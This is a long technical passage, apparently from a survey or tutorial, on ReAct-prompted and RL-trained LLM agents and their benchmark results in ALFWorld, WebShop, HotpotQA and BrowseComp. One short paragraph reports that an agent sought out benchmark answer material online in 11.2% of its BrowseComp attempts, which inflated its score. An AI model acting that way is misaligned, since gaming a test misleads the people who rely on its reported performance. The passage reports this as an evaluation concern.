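| Voting, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Each combination beat both single methods on HotpotQA and FEVER. Starting with ReAct worked best on HotpotQA, at 35.1, and starting with the vote worked best on FEVER, at 64.6.

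When ReAct goes first, only the questions it leaves unanswered pass to the vote. These would otherwise score zero, so the vote cannot lower the score. The rise from 27.4 to 35.1 on HotpotQA therefore means that the vote correctly answered an additional 7.7% of all questions. On FEVER, it added only 1.1% of claims. One likely reason is that an agent that finds nothing on FEVER can still answer "not enough info", as it did for Soyuz, and so never triggers the switch to the vote. The switch also cannot correct a wrong answer from ReAct, because it happens only when there is no answer.

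Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from voting, which alone scored six points higher than ReAct. The better combination added only 1.7 more. On FEVER, where looking things up matters more, the better combination scored 4.2 points higher than voting alone. Yao and colleagues did not report a vote among 21 ReAct trajectories, so it is unclear how much of ReAct's deficit on HotpotQA came from having only one attempt.

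Voting takes a lot of computation, since the model has to write 21 chains of thought for each question. The combinations of voting and ReAct needed only three to five samples to match voting alone with 21, although they also had to run the ReAct steps.

### The trained systems of the time

Yao and colleagues also list the best results from supervised systems, which learn from large numbers of labelled examples. These systems scored 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER, far above any prompting method. In their blog post, Yao and colleagues say that the HotpotQA system used around 140,000 examples and the FEVER system around 90,000. They seem to have swapped the numbers, because HotpotQA has only 112,779 questions in total, about 90,000 of them for training.

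The HotpotQA result comes from *Adaptive Information Seeking for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021). Its system, AISO, is an agent that acts without writing thoughts. At each step it chooses between a keyword search, a search by meaning, following a link and answering. It learned by imitating an "oracle" program that had access to the correct evidence and answer. AISO read about 36 passages per question and could take up to 1,000 steps, whereas ReAct had seven steps and a deliberately weak search tool. AISO had also learned from the dataset what form the answers take, which helps with exact match. The gap of more than 30 points therefore reflects differences in training, tools and answer style, and is weak evidence about whether thoughts are useful.

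The FEVER comparison is misleading because the score of 89.5 is for a version of the task with only two labels, "supports" and "refutes", while ReAct's prompts use all three. The score comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system trained to retrieve passages from Wikipedia and generate an answer from them. On the three-label version, Lewis and colleagues scored 72.5, and the best system they knew of scored 76.8. The best ReAct combination was therefore about 12 points behind the leading trained system, rather than the 25 points the comparison suggests.

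Lewis and colleagues also trained their text generator, BART, which has 400 million parameters, without access to Wikipedia. It scored 64.0 on the three-label task, almost the same as the 64.6 that PaLM achieved using a search tool, a vote and over a thousand times as many parameters. BART was trained on many labelled claims, whereas PaLM was given only three. A model can evidently learn to predict many of FEVER's labels without looking anything up, so a score in the low sixties is weak evidence that an agent has checked its facts.

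Yao and colleagues concluded that prompting still fell well short of specialised systems and that training on more human-written examples might be a better way to improve ReAct. Their first training experiment, on HotpotQA, supported this. Today's search agents learn to alternate reasoning and action during training.

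## Results on household and shopping tasks, and the dispute over what caused them

Adding thoughts to an agent that could already search raised its scores on HotpotQA and FEVER by only about two points. Yao and colleagues found much larger gains in ALFWorld and WebShop, where tasks take more actions and give an agent more chances to lose track. Other researchers have since repeated the experiments with newer models, and one group concluded that the thoughts had little to do with the gains.

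### ALFWorld

ALFWorld has six types of household task. The agent may have to put an object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. It has to go to a table or drawer to find out what is there. A house can have more than 50 such places, so it helps to know that a desk lamp is probably on a desk.

For each task type, Yao and colleagues wrote three exemplars and put two in the prompt. Three exemplars give six ordered pairs, so they ran PaLM 540B six times on the same 134 games, all from outside the training set. They compared ReAct with the act-only agent and with BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type. The table gives success rates in percent.

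| Method | Put | Clean | Heat | Cool | Examine | Put two | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, best of 6 | 92 | 58 | 96 | 86 | 78 | 41 | 71 |
| ReAct, average of 6 | 65 | 39 | 83 | 76 | 55 | 24 | 57 |
| Act-only, best of 6 | 88 | 42 | 74 | 67 | 72 | 41 | 45 |
| BUTLER, best of 8 | 46 | 39 | 74 | 100 | 22 | 24 | 37 |

Yao and colleagues claimed a 34-point lead in ALFWorld by comparing the best of six ReAct runs (71%) with the best of eight BUTLER runs (37%). The average ReAct run was 20 points above BUTLER's best, and the worst, at 48%, was 11 points above it. ReAct therefore beat BUTLER with every prompt, but a builder who writes a single prompt should expect a lead well under 34 points.

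BUTLER was also a fairly weak baseline. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that other researchers had trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on 3,553 games and achieved much better results than BUTLER. They left that agent out of their comparison because it was trained on all six task types together.

Comparing ReAct with the act-only agent is a better test of the thoughts, because that agent uses the same model and the same exemplars with the thoughts removed. ReAct's best run beat the act-only agent's best run by 26 points. The paper gives no average for the act-only agent, but it reports that ReAct's success rate was 33% to 90% higher in relative terms across the six matched runs, and 62% higher on average. Since ReAct averaged 57%, the act-only average must have been roughly $57 / 1.62 \approx 35$%, which makes the typical gap about 22 points.

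The results for the separate task types suggest a smaller gap. The six figures in the act-only row average 64%, far above the 45% in the last column, probably because each task column gives the best of six prompts for that task, while the last column gives the best single run over all tasks. In the row of ReAct averages, the six figures average 57%, which matches the last column. Each task type has its own exemplars, so a builder could use the best pair for each type. If the six types were equally common, the act-only agent would then score about 64% and ReAct about 75%, a gap of 11 points. Choosing prompts by their results on the test games inflates both scores, but the calculation shows that the act-only agent's performance depended heavily on which exemplars it had, which matters for the later dispute.

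Thoughts helped most on cleaning, heating and cooling tasks, where the agent has to find an object, take it to an appliance and then put it away. This fits the idea that thoughts keep the agent from losing track of sub-goals. But tasks that involve putting two objects somewhere also have several sub-goals, and on those the best scores with and without thoughts were equal. These differences are rough, because each task type has only about 22 games and one game changes a score by four or five points.

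Yao and colleagues also ran the 134 games with GPT-3, using the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. GPT-3 succeeded in 78.4% of them, compared with 70.9% for PaLM, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. This shows that the ReAct prompt works with a second model, but it does not show whether the thoughts helped, because the comparison did not include an act-only GPT-3.

### Restricting what the thoughts can contain

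Another experiment tested whether the kind of thought matters. Yao and colleagues rewrote the exemplars in the style of Inner Monologue, the earlier robot system, so that their thoughts only broke down the current goal and stated the current sub-goal. The agent no longer had examples of noticing that a sub-goal was finished, working out the next one, or using common sense about where an object might be.

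When the agent's thoughts were restricted, the success rate of its best run fell from 71% to 53%, and the average fell from 57% to 48%. The restricted agent often misjudged whether it had finished a sub-goal and had trouble guessing where objects were. On average, it did much worse at examining objects (23% against 55%) but much better at cleaning them (59% against 39%).

The rewritten exemplars also contained more thoughts than the originals, so the experiment cannot show whether the content or the number of thoughts caused the drop. The best run with restricted thoughts still beat the best act-only run by eight points.

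### WebShop

WebShop is a simulated shop that lists 1.18 million real products. In a typical task, the agent must buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. It can search, open a product, choose options such as colour, and buy. An attempt succeeds if the purchase meets every requirement. A separate score measures the share of requested attributes that the product has. Yao and colleagues gave the agent one example and tested it on 500 instructions.

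| Method | Score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0 |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6 |

The imitation-trained agent learned from 1,012 human trajectories, and the reinforcement-trained one was trained on a further 10,587 instructions. PaLM matched both with a single example and no thoughts. Adding thoughts raised its success rate by 9.9 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

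The score rose by only 4.3 points, less than half as much as the success rate. The thoughts seem to have helped the agent turn near misses into complete successes, for example by checking the size and colour options against the instruction before buying. Human experts, who looked at more products and reworded their searches more often, were still almost 20 points ahead.

### The challenge from Arizona State University

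In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed only the exemplars in the published ALFWorld code. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 on all 134 games but, to save money, tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60, ten of each type.

Some of their changes concern where the thoughts appear. In one, they gathered all of an exemplar's thoughts into a single plan at the start, changing "now I find a spray bottle" to "once I find a spray bottle". In another, they did the same and also replaced the names of objects and places with phrases such as "the object".

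Other versions changed what the thoughts contained. The placebo version replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Others reversed the order of sentences within thoughts, or added two failed actions with or without an explanation of the failure.

The remaining changes make the exemplars less like the task. They include using synonyms for objects, changing the goal location and adding pointless repeated actions, showing only the shortest solution, and taking one or both exemplars from a different task type. One version supplies six exemplars, one for each task type.

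| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Same, without names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
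| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| New location, repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| One from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| One from each task type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |

Verma and colleagues base their argument mainly on three results. Moving the thoughts to the start raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 27.6% to 46.6% and also helped the other two GPT models. Placebo thoughts did little harm to the GPT models, and GPT-4's score improved. When both exemplars came from another task type, every model's score fell below 7%. They conclude that neither the alternation of thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. In their view, the model succeeds by imitating exemplars that closely resemble the task.

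### What follows from these numbers

The experiment compares agents that write a plan as one long thought at the start of the task with agents that write several shorter thoughts along the way. Both kinds act, read each observation and use it to choose the next action. The early plan worked better on three models, which is evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions in ALFWorld, but not against using thoughts.

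ALFWorld also suits early planning unusually well. Every heating task has the same stages, and nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it. In the Colorado question from HotpotQA, by contrast, the agent could not plan a search for the High Plains until it had read that the eastern sector extends there. In a later version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) acknowledge that the thoughts can be collected at the start only because the environment does not change by itself.

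They also print an example of a thought doing harm midway through a task, which was to put a pencil on a shelf. The ReAct agent took the pencil to an empty shelf, wrote that it needed to find another shelf because this one was empty, and eventually failed. The agent with a plan at the start never reconsidered, and it succeeded.

Claude 3 Opus was the best of the four as a ReAct agent, and it shows a different pattern. Moving the thoughts to the start lowered its success rate from 56.6% to 50%, which is a difference of four games out of 60. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

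$$\sqrt{\frac{0.566 \times 0.434}{60} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.09,$$

or nine percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. The placebo result is harder to dismiss. Claude fell from 34 successes to 18, about three standard errors. The content of its thoughts evidently mattered, even if their position did not. Perhaps only a fairly capable model can make use of its own thoughts, but one model is thin support for a general rule.

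Bhambri and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals that are as wide as if every model had played 100 games. The intervals are therefore too narrow for the models that played 60 games and too wide for those that played 134. The later version also raises GPT-3.5-Instruct's original ReAct score from 44.7% to 50.7% but leaves its other scores unchanged. As a result, the drop in that model's score with placebo thoughts grows from about four points to about ten.

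The most dramatic result is the collapse with exemplars from another task type. Part of the explanation is that the prompt doesn't list the commands, so the agent has to learn their wording from the exemplars. An agent with a heating task, for example, saw exemplars of putting an object somewhere, which never use the heating command. By the same reasoning, five of the six pairings leave out a command that the task needs, and a person given the same prompt would also have to guess it.

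Missing commands cannot explain every failure. When Verma and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Instruct how to put one object somewhere and asked it to do the same with two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, although the exemplars contained every command it needed. The models of 2024 generalised badly from their exemplars, but this weakness is not specific to alternating thoughts and actions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate also fell, from 46.6% to 10.4%, when all the thoughts were at the start and both exemplars came from another task type.

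The synonym test has a more basic flaw. The prompt printed in the later paper contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". A search-and-replace had apparently turned "pen" into "ballpointpen" inside "open", just as it turned "potato" into "saucepanato". An agent that imitates this exemplar will issue a command the game does not recognise. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% therefore does not show that ordinary synonyms confuse it, although it fits the claim that the model copies its exemplars closely.

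### The act-only agent in the later version

The 2024 paper did not include an act-only agent, so it lacked the most direct test of whether thoughts help. Bhambri and colleagues added an act-only agent and a newer version of GPT-4.

| Model | Games | Act-only (%) | ReAct (%) | Thoughts at the start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 |
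| GPT-4 (newer version) | 60 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 |

ReAct beat the act-only agent on two of the four models and lost on the other two. The agent with thoughts only at the start beat the act-only agent on three, so even in this study an agent with some written reasoning usually did better than one with none. GPT-4 was the exception, with 42 successes out of 60 without thoughts, the highest ALFWorld score in the study, and 16 with them.

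GPT-4's low ReAct score seems to depend on details of the exemplars. The score doubled to 53.3% when the exemplars showed the shortest solution, even though they still had thoughts between the actions. It rose to 60% when the exemplars included failed actions. Bhambri and colleagues think the model benefited from seeing mistakes, but the prompt they print for that version contains no thoughts, so it is essentially an act-only prompt with two mistakes added. Its high score may therefore have the same cause as the act-only agent's.

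Output format also had a large effect. The Claude models scored 0% with the original prompt and improved only after the researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. GPT-4o scored 0% with every set of exemplars because it wrote justifications before its commands, and the game could not interpret this output. The researchers chose not to write a more tolerant program to extract the commands, so that all models faced the same conditions. This is fair for comparing how models cope with one fixed format, but a low score may have little to do with planning.

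The WebShop results are too low to settle the dispute. PaLM had scored 40% with ReAct prompts and 30% with act-only prompts, but the six models scored between 1% and 8% with either. Bhambri and colleagues could not obtain the original test instructions, so they drew their own sample, which they think may have made the exemplar less relevant. This seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, because the original exemplar was also used for 500 varied instructions. Some models were tested on only 50 instructions, so the difference between 4% and 8% is two successful purchases.

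### ReflAct

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on all 134 ALFWorld games, using a prompt that the models could follow, with verbal instructions and one exemplar. With ReAct, GPT-4o succeeded in 85.1% of games, compared with 0% in the Arizona State study. Llama 3.1 8B, which also scored 0% in that study, reached 29.1%.

Their "plan first" agent writes one thought before its first action and none afterwards. ReflAct, their own method, changes what the agent writes about. Under the ReAct instruction, the agent is to think about its current condition and plan its future actions, whereas under ReflAct it is to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". In one exemplar, a ReAct thought reads "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it." In the corresponding reflection, the agent notes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle,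 which brings it closer to placing the bottle on the toilet.

| Model | No thoughts (%) | ReAct (%) | Plan first (%) | ReflAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

ReAct beat the agent without thoughts on all four models, by 7 to 28 points. This contradicts the broad claim that thoughts make little difference. But the plan-first agent matched or beat ReAct on every model, which supports the narrower claim that an ALFWorld agent can do its thinking at the start.

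That pattern did not hold in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments that Kim and colleagues also used. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 27.5% of tasks with ReAct, 14.7% with a plan at the start and 14.2% with no thoughts. The researchers think the early plan barely helped because the small model had difficulty remembering and following it. GPT-4o did about equally well with ReAct or an early plan.

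ReflAct had the highest success rate in ALFWorld with all four models. The researchers report an average improvement of 36.4% over ReAct, but this is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose success rate doubled. The success rate rose by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and by only 2, or three games, with Llama 3.1 70B.

ReflAct and ReAct also differ in how often the agent thinks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of what the thoughts contain. The ReflAct exemplar for ALFWorld has a reflection before each of its six actions, while the ReAct exemplar has only three thoughts. To check whether describing the situation was enough, Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B state its situation, its goal, or both, with or without a thought about the next action. These versions scored between about 21% and 40%, well below ReflAct's 60.5%. For that model, at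 least, relating the situation to the goal seems to matter. The earlier experiment with restricted thoughts also suggests this, since those thoughts named a goal and a sub-goal without checking whether the agent had achieved them.

### Whether the action follows the thought

Kim and colleagues tested whether changing an agent's thought changes its next action, using a game in which Llama 3.1 8B had to heat an apple and put it in the bin. They paused the game just after the agent had opened the microwave and tried several different thoughts in the prompt. With no thought, heating was the most likely action, but the model gave some probability to moving away or putting the apple down. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while a false or conflicting one made unsuitable actions more likely.

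They then measured the entropy of the model's choice over all 134 games,

$$H = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid c) \log \pi(a \mid c),$$

which is zero when the model is certain of its next action and grows as the probability spreads out. It averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. Assuming natural logarithms, this is like going from a choice between 3.4 equally likely actions to a choice between 1.35. Thoughts made the model much more decisive, but a decisive model can be wrong.

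This helps explain why writing thoughts helps the agent in some games and hurts it in others. With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, the ReAct agent and the agent without thoughts each lost some games that the other won. In one game that only the ReAct agent lost, it was looking for a bar of soap. It took a bottle of soap from a cabinet and put it back, then wrote a thought that sent it to the same cabinet again, and got stuck in a loop.

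Verma and colleagues also report how often the action immediately after a thought was invalid. The rate was 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model that never managed the command format. They take this as a sign that models cannot put their thoughts into practice. But these rates count against thoughts only if they are higher than the rates for actions with no thought before them. An invalid action can also be consistent with the thought before it. An agent that decides to cool a lettuce and issues the command from across the room is acting on its thought, but the game rejects the command because the agent is not at the fridge.

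Measurements of mismatch can also be wrong when software has to infer what the model decided. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents in a different setting almost always carried out the decision they stated. A program that searched the free text for the decision overstated the mismatch about tenfold, because the reasoning mentioned several options and the program often picked the wrong one.

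### Tests from 2026

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined agents trained to reason before each action in ALFWorld and two other environments. At each step, they made the model skip its reasoning by starting its reply with the marker that opens an action, then compared this immediate action with the one the model chose after reasoning.

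Throughout training, the actions chosen after reasoning were better than those chosen without it, but both improved in parallel, so the advantage of reasoning did not grow. The two also matched more often as training went on, so the model could increasingly choose the same action from just the task and the record so far.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning taken from elsewhere that supported a different action. Later in training, the ALFWorld agents more often ignored the replacement and kept to their original choice. This helps when the reasoning is wrong, but it also means that a trained agent's thoughts have less influence on its actions. Editing a thought to redirect such an agent, as Yao and colleagues did with the keychain game, may therefore have less effect.

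Outside household tasks, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing the "think" tool from an agent for solving abstract puzzles reduced the share solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75%. The 95% interval for the loss is 2.5 to 9 points, so the tool did help, though removing it also cut the cost by 32%. The experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from the extra computation or from having a separate place to write.

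ReAct and ReflAct are still used as baselines in ALFWorld. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested both with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models. It added a separate program that tracks where an object could be. If there are ten possible places, each starts with a probability of 1/10. When the agent searches one and finds nothing, the probability for that place drops to zero and the other nine rise to 1/9. The agent can query the program for an object's location and receives a ranked list of places.

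Kumar and colleagues found that access to this information improved performance. Both of their agents already wrote thoughts, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from the thoughts. Such access also addresses the mistake in the soap game, where the agent had seen inside the cabinet but didn't take this into account in its next thought.

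## Training the loop into the model

In most of the experiments described so far, the model learned the ReAct format from its prompt, and its parameters stayed fixed. Developers can instead train the model to reason and call tools in a loop without solved examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA in the original paper, and developers of search agents have since developed the method much further.

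### Fine-tuning on successful trajectories

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Writing thousands of trajectories by hand would have taken too long, so Yao and colleagues had a prompted ReAct agent generate them and kept 3,000 that ended in the correct answer. Selecting them required an answer key, but nobody had to check the thoughts. Some of the 3,000 probably contained false reasoning, since ReAct sometimes reached correct answers that way.

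They then trained versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters to reproduce each full trajectory from the question alone. For comparison, they also trained both sizes on examples of standard prompting, chain-of-thought prompting and acting without thoughts.

With both models, ReAct went from the worst of the four methods before training to the best after it. The untrained models had trouble learning to reason and act from a few exemplars. Once trained, the 8-billion-parameter ReAct agent beat every prompting method used with the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter agent beat every prompting method used with PaLM 540B. On HotpotQA, training on 3,000 examples therefore improved performance more than a roughly eightfold increase in model size.

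The act-only agent also did much better after training than the two methods without search, so the improvement did not come from thoughts alone. Yao and colleagues argue that training on answers teaches a model facts, some possibly invented, while training on trajectories teaches it how to find facts. A model that learns to search for a person, read the page and search again can use the same procedure on a new question, whereas memorising "Malfunkshun" as the answer to one question does not help it with the next.

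The length of training fits this explanation. The ReAct and act-only models generally kept improving with more training, and the researchers trained them for 4,000 steps of 64 examples each, or about 85 passes over the data. The models without search soon got worse, so the researchers stopped training the smaller ones after 2,000 steps and the larger ones after 1,000.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Search-R1*, because they trained on two sets of questions and tested on seven. Their main model was Qwen2.5 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers raised its score on Natural Questions, one of the training sets, from 13.4% to 31.8%, but lowered its score on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, from 40.8% to 35.4%. Training the model to search raised the TriviaQA score to 63.8%. Much of that rise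 came from access to Wikipedia, since an untrained model that ran one search before answering scored 58.5%. The remaining five points are a better estimate of what the training added.

### Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories

A model that imitates trajectories can learn only what those trajectories contain. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. One round of Jin and colleagues' method works as follows.

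1. The program gives the model a question and a short instruction. The model is to reason each time it gets new information, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer when it is ready. The prompt contains no solved example.
2. The model writes until it completes a search request. The program pauses it, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds them to the context and lets the model continue. An attempt can have up to four actions. If the model produces neither a search nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.
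3. The program compares the final answer with the reference answer. An exact match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Good thoughts and useful searches earn nothing by themselves.
4. The program marks which text the model wrote and which came from Wikipedia, and excludes the Wikipedia text from the training calculation.
5. The program adjusts the parameters to make the model's own text more likely if the attempt went better than expected, and less likely if it went worse.

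The update in the last step maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t \min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr).$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens of the attempt, the pieces of text the model reads and writes. $I_t$ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for one from Wikipedia. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote it. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than expected the attempt turned out. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, moving a probability more than 20% in the favoured direction brings no further gain, which prevents sudden large changes. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

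Jin and colleagues mostly used a second model to estimate the expected reward. A simpler option, which Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes, is to sample several attempts at the same question and compare each reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G).$$

If two of five attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.4, so the correct attempts get an advantage of 0.6 and the others get −0.4. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Jin and colleagues found that the model learned faster with the group method, but its reward could collapse after many training steps.

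Unless the retrieved text is excluded, the update also makes the model more likely to write the Wikipedia passages from its successful attempts, although it did not choose their wording. Excluding this text raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over the seven datasets from 34.3% to 43.1%. A 3-billion-parameter model's average rose from 26.2% to 30.3%, though it did slightly worse on two of the datasets. This exclusion is a later change to the method of Yao and colleagues, who trained their models to reproduce the observations along with everything else.

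The table gives exact-match scores for the 7-billion model.

| Method | HotpotQA (%) | Average of seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Prompted to alternate reasoning and search | 13.3 | 23.9 |
| One search, then an answer | 29.9 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 24.2 | 27.6 |
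| Reinforcement learning with search | 43.3 | 43.1 |

Before training, alternating reasoning and search was worse than running a single search. After training, it was almost 13 points better on average. A model of this size evidently could not use the loop well from a prompt alone, which matches what Yao and colleagues saw with the smaller PaLM models. The trained model also scored 15 points higher than one trained by reinforcement learning without search. Both could learn from the reward what form the answers should take, so the gap must come from searching.

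The trained model scored far higher on HotpotQA than PaLM 540B did with a ReAct prompt (27.4%), even though PaLM has about 77 times as many parameters. The trained model also had a better search tool, so training does not account for the whole difference.

In one example, the question was where the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born. The model trained without search wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent found that the perfume was by Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found that it was McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search for McComb's location before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model verifying its own answer. But before the third search, the model wrote that it needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is, which looks more like confusion. The reward cannot discourage unnecessary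 searches like this one, because a correct answer receives 1 regardless of how many searches the model ran.

### Training for longer searches

Jin and colleagues' agent could take only four actions. The agent in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* can make up to 128 tool calls, using web search, a page reader, Google Scholar, a file reader and a Python interpreter. Its developers kept the plain ReAct loop because they argue that elaborate hand-designed frameworks tend to become obsolete as models improve.

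The developers concentrated on training instead. The model first learned from many machine-generated examples of planning, reasoning and tool use, then imitated filtered trajectories from other open models, and finally was trained with reinforcement learning using a reward of 0 or 1. The developers removed questions that the model always or never solved, since these give no advantage to learn from. They also added caching, retries and backup services to the tools so that a failed web request would not look like a mistake by the model. In their experience, good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm.

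The agent scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.0%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.2% and OpenAI's o3 49.7% when run as prompted ReAct agents. The report lists o3 among the systems its agent outperforms, which is true on several other tests but not on this one.

During a long search, the record can outgrow the amount of text the model can read. A common solution is compaction, in which the model summarises the record and continues from the summary. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how the length limit can interfere with training. Its starting model, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 18.3% on BrowseComp, and imitating good trajectories raised this to 55.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lowered the score to 47.0%, because many attempts ran past the limit. Adding compaction during training brought it back to 55.0%.

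Compaction splits an attempt into pieces, and averaging over each piece gives too much weight to the short ones. If an attempt of 1,000 tokens splits into pieces of 900 and 100, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as one in the long piece. Pang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each piece's advantage by its share of the total length, here 0.9 and 0.1. Their full method, with this correction, reached 61.6%. Imitation therefore produced about 37 of the 43 points gained, and reinforcement learning about six. The intermediate scores come from a sample of 200 questions, so the six points are less certain than the 37.

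BrowseComp scores may also overstate how well agents search, because agents can come across the test's answers online. One agent from another group tried to reach material about the benchmark in 11.2% of its attempts, and blocking that material lowered its score from 63.4% to 58.3%. Pang and colleagues blocked such material for their own agent. They also found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of the questions without searching. An agent that already suspects the answer only has to confirm it, which is much easier than finding it.

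### What remains of the 2022 recipe

A trained model no longer needs someone to write out thoughts for it to imitate. *When Should Agents Think?* tests models using built-in tool calls with reasoning switched on, and its prompts for science experiments, shopping and question answering contain no examples. The science prompt is one short paragraph that tells the model to call exactly one of the provided functions each turn and explains which error message means that an action was invalid, but does not tell the model to think. The Tongyi developers did not reward correct formatting, because the model had already learned the format by imitation.

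| Part of the loop | ReAct in 2022 | Trained agents in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the format | One to six handwritten exemplars | Training, plus a short instruction |
| Issuing an action | A text command that the program must find | A built-in tool call |
| Choosing the next words | Always the most probable | Random sampling, sometimes with a penalty for repetition |
| Limit on length | Five or seven steps for questions | 30 turns to 128 tool calls |
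| Record too long to read | No provision | Summarise and continue |

Tongyi's agent uses both random sampling and a repetition penalty, which should make the repetition loop less likely if greedy decoding was the cause.

The surrounding program still does what it did in 2022. Examples can still help with a specialised task, as they did with the airline rules in Anthropic's test of its "think" tool. But a builder can now start with a plain instruction and a list of tools, and add examples only if the agent fails.

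### Learning when to think

In 2022, Yao and colleagues chose by hand how often their exemplars included a thought. *When Should Agents Think?* describes a way for a model to learn this from successful trajectories. One thought can support several later actions. For example, after an agent writes a plan for finding and heating a pan, it may need no further reasoning to walk to the kitchen.

To find unnecessary thoughts, the researchers start at the second turn, delete the thought and measure how probable the original actions remain. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability of an action's tokens, they accept the deletion only if

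$$\ell(\text{action with the thought}) - \ell(\text{action without it}) \le 0.001$$

for the current action and every later one. This allows the typical probability of a token to fall by only about 0.1%. They then move to the next turn, keeping any deletions they have already made. The check is fairly cheap because the model only has to score existing text.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on shortened trajectories from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. During reinforcement learning, they repeated the check on each of Qwen's own successful attempts, stopped rewarding the unnecessary thoughts and trained the model to end its reasoning immediately at those points. The table compares the result with the same model after ordinary training on trajectories with all their reasoning. AppWorld consists of everyday tasks in simulated apps. DeepSearch contains 400 questions from seven datasets,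 including HotpotQA.

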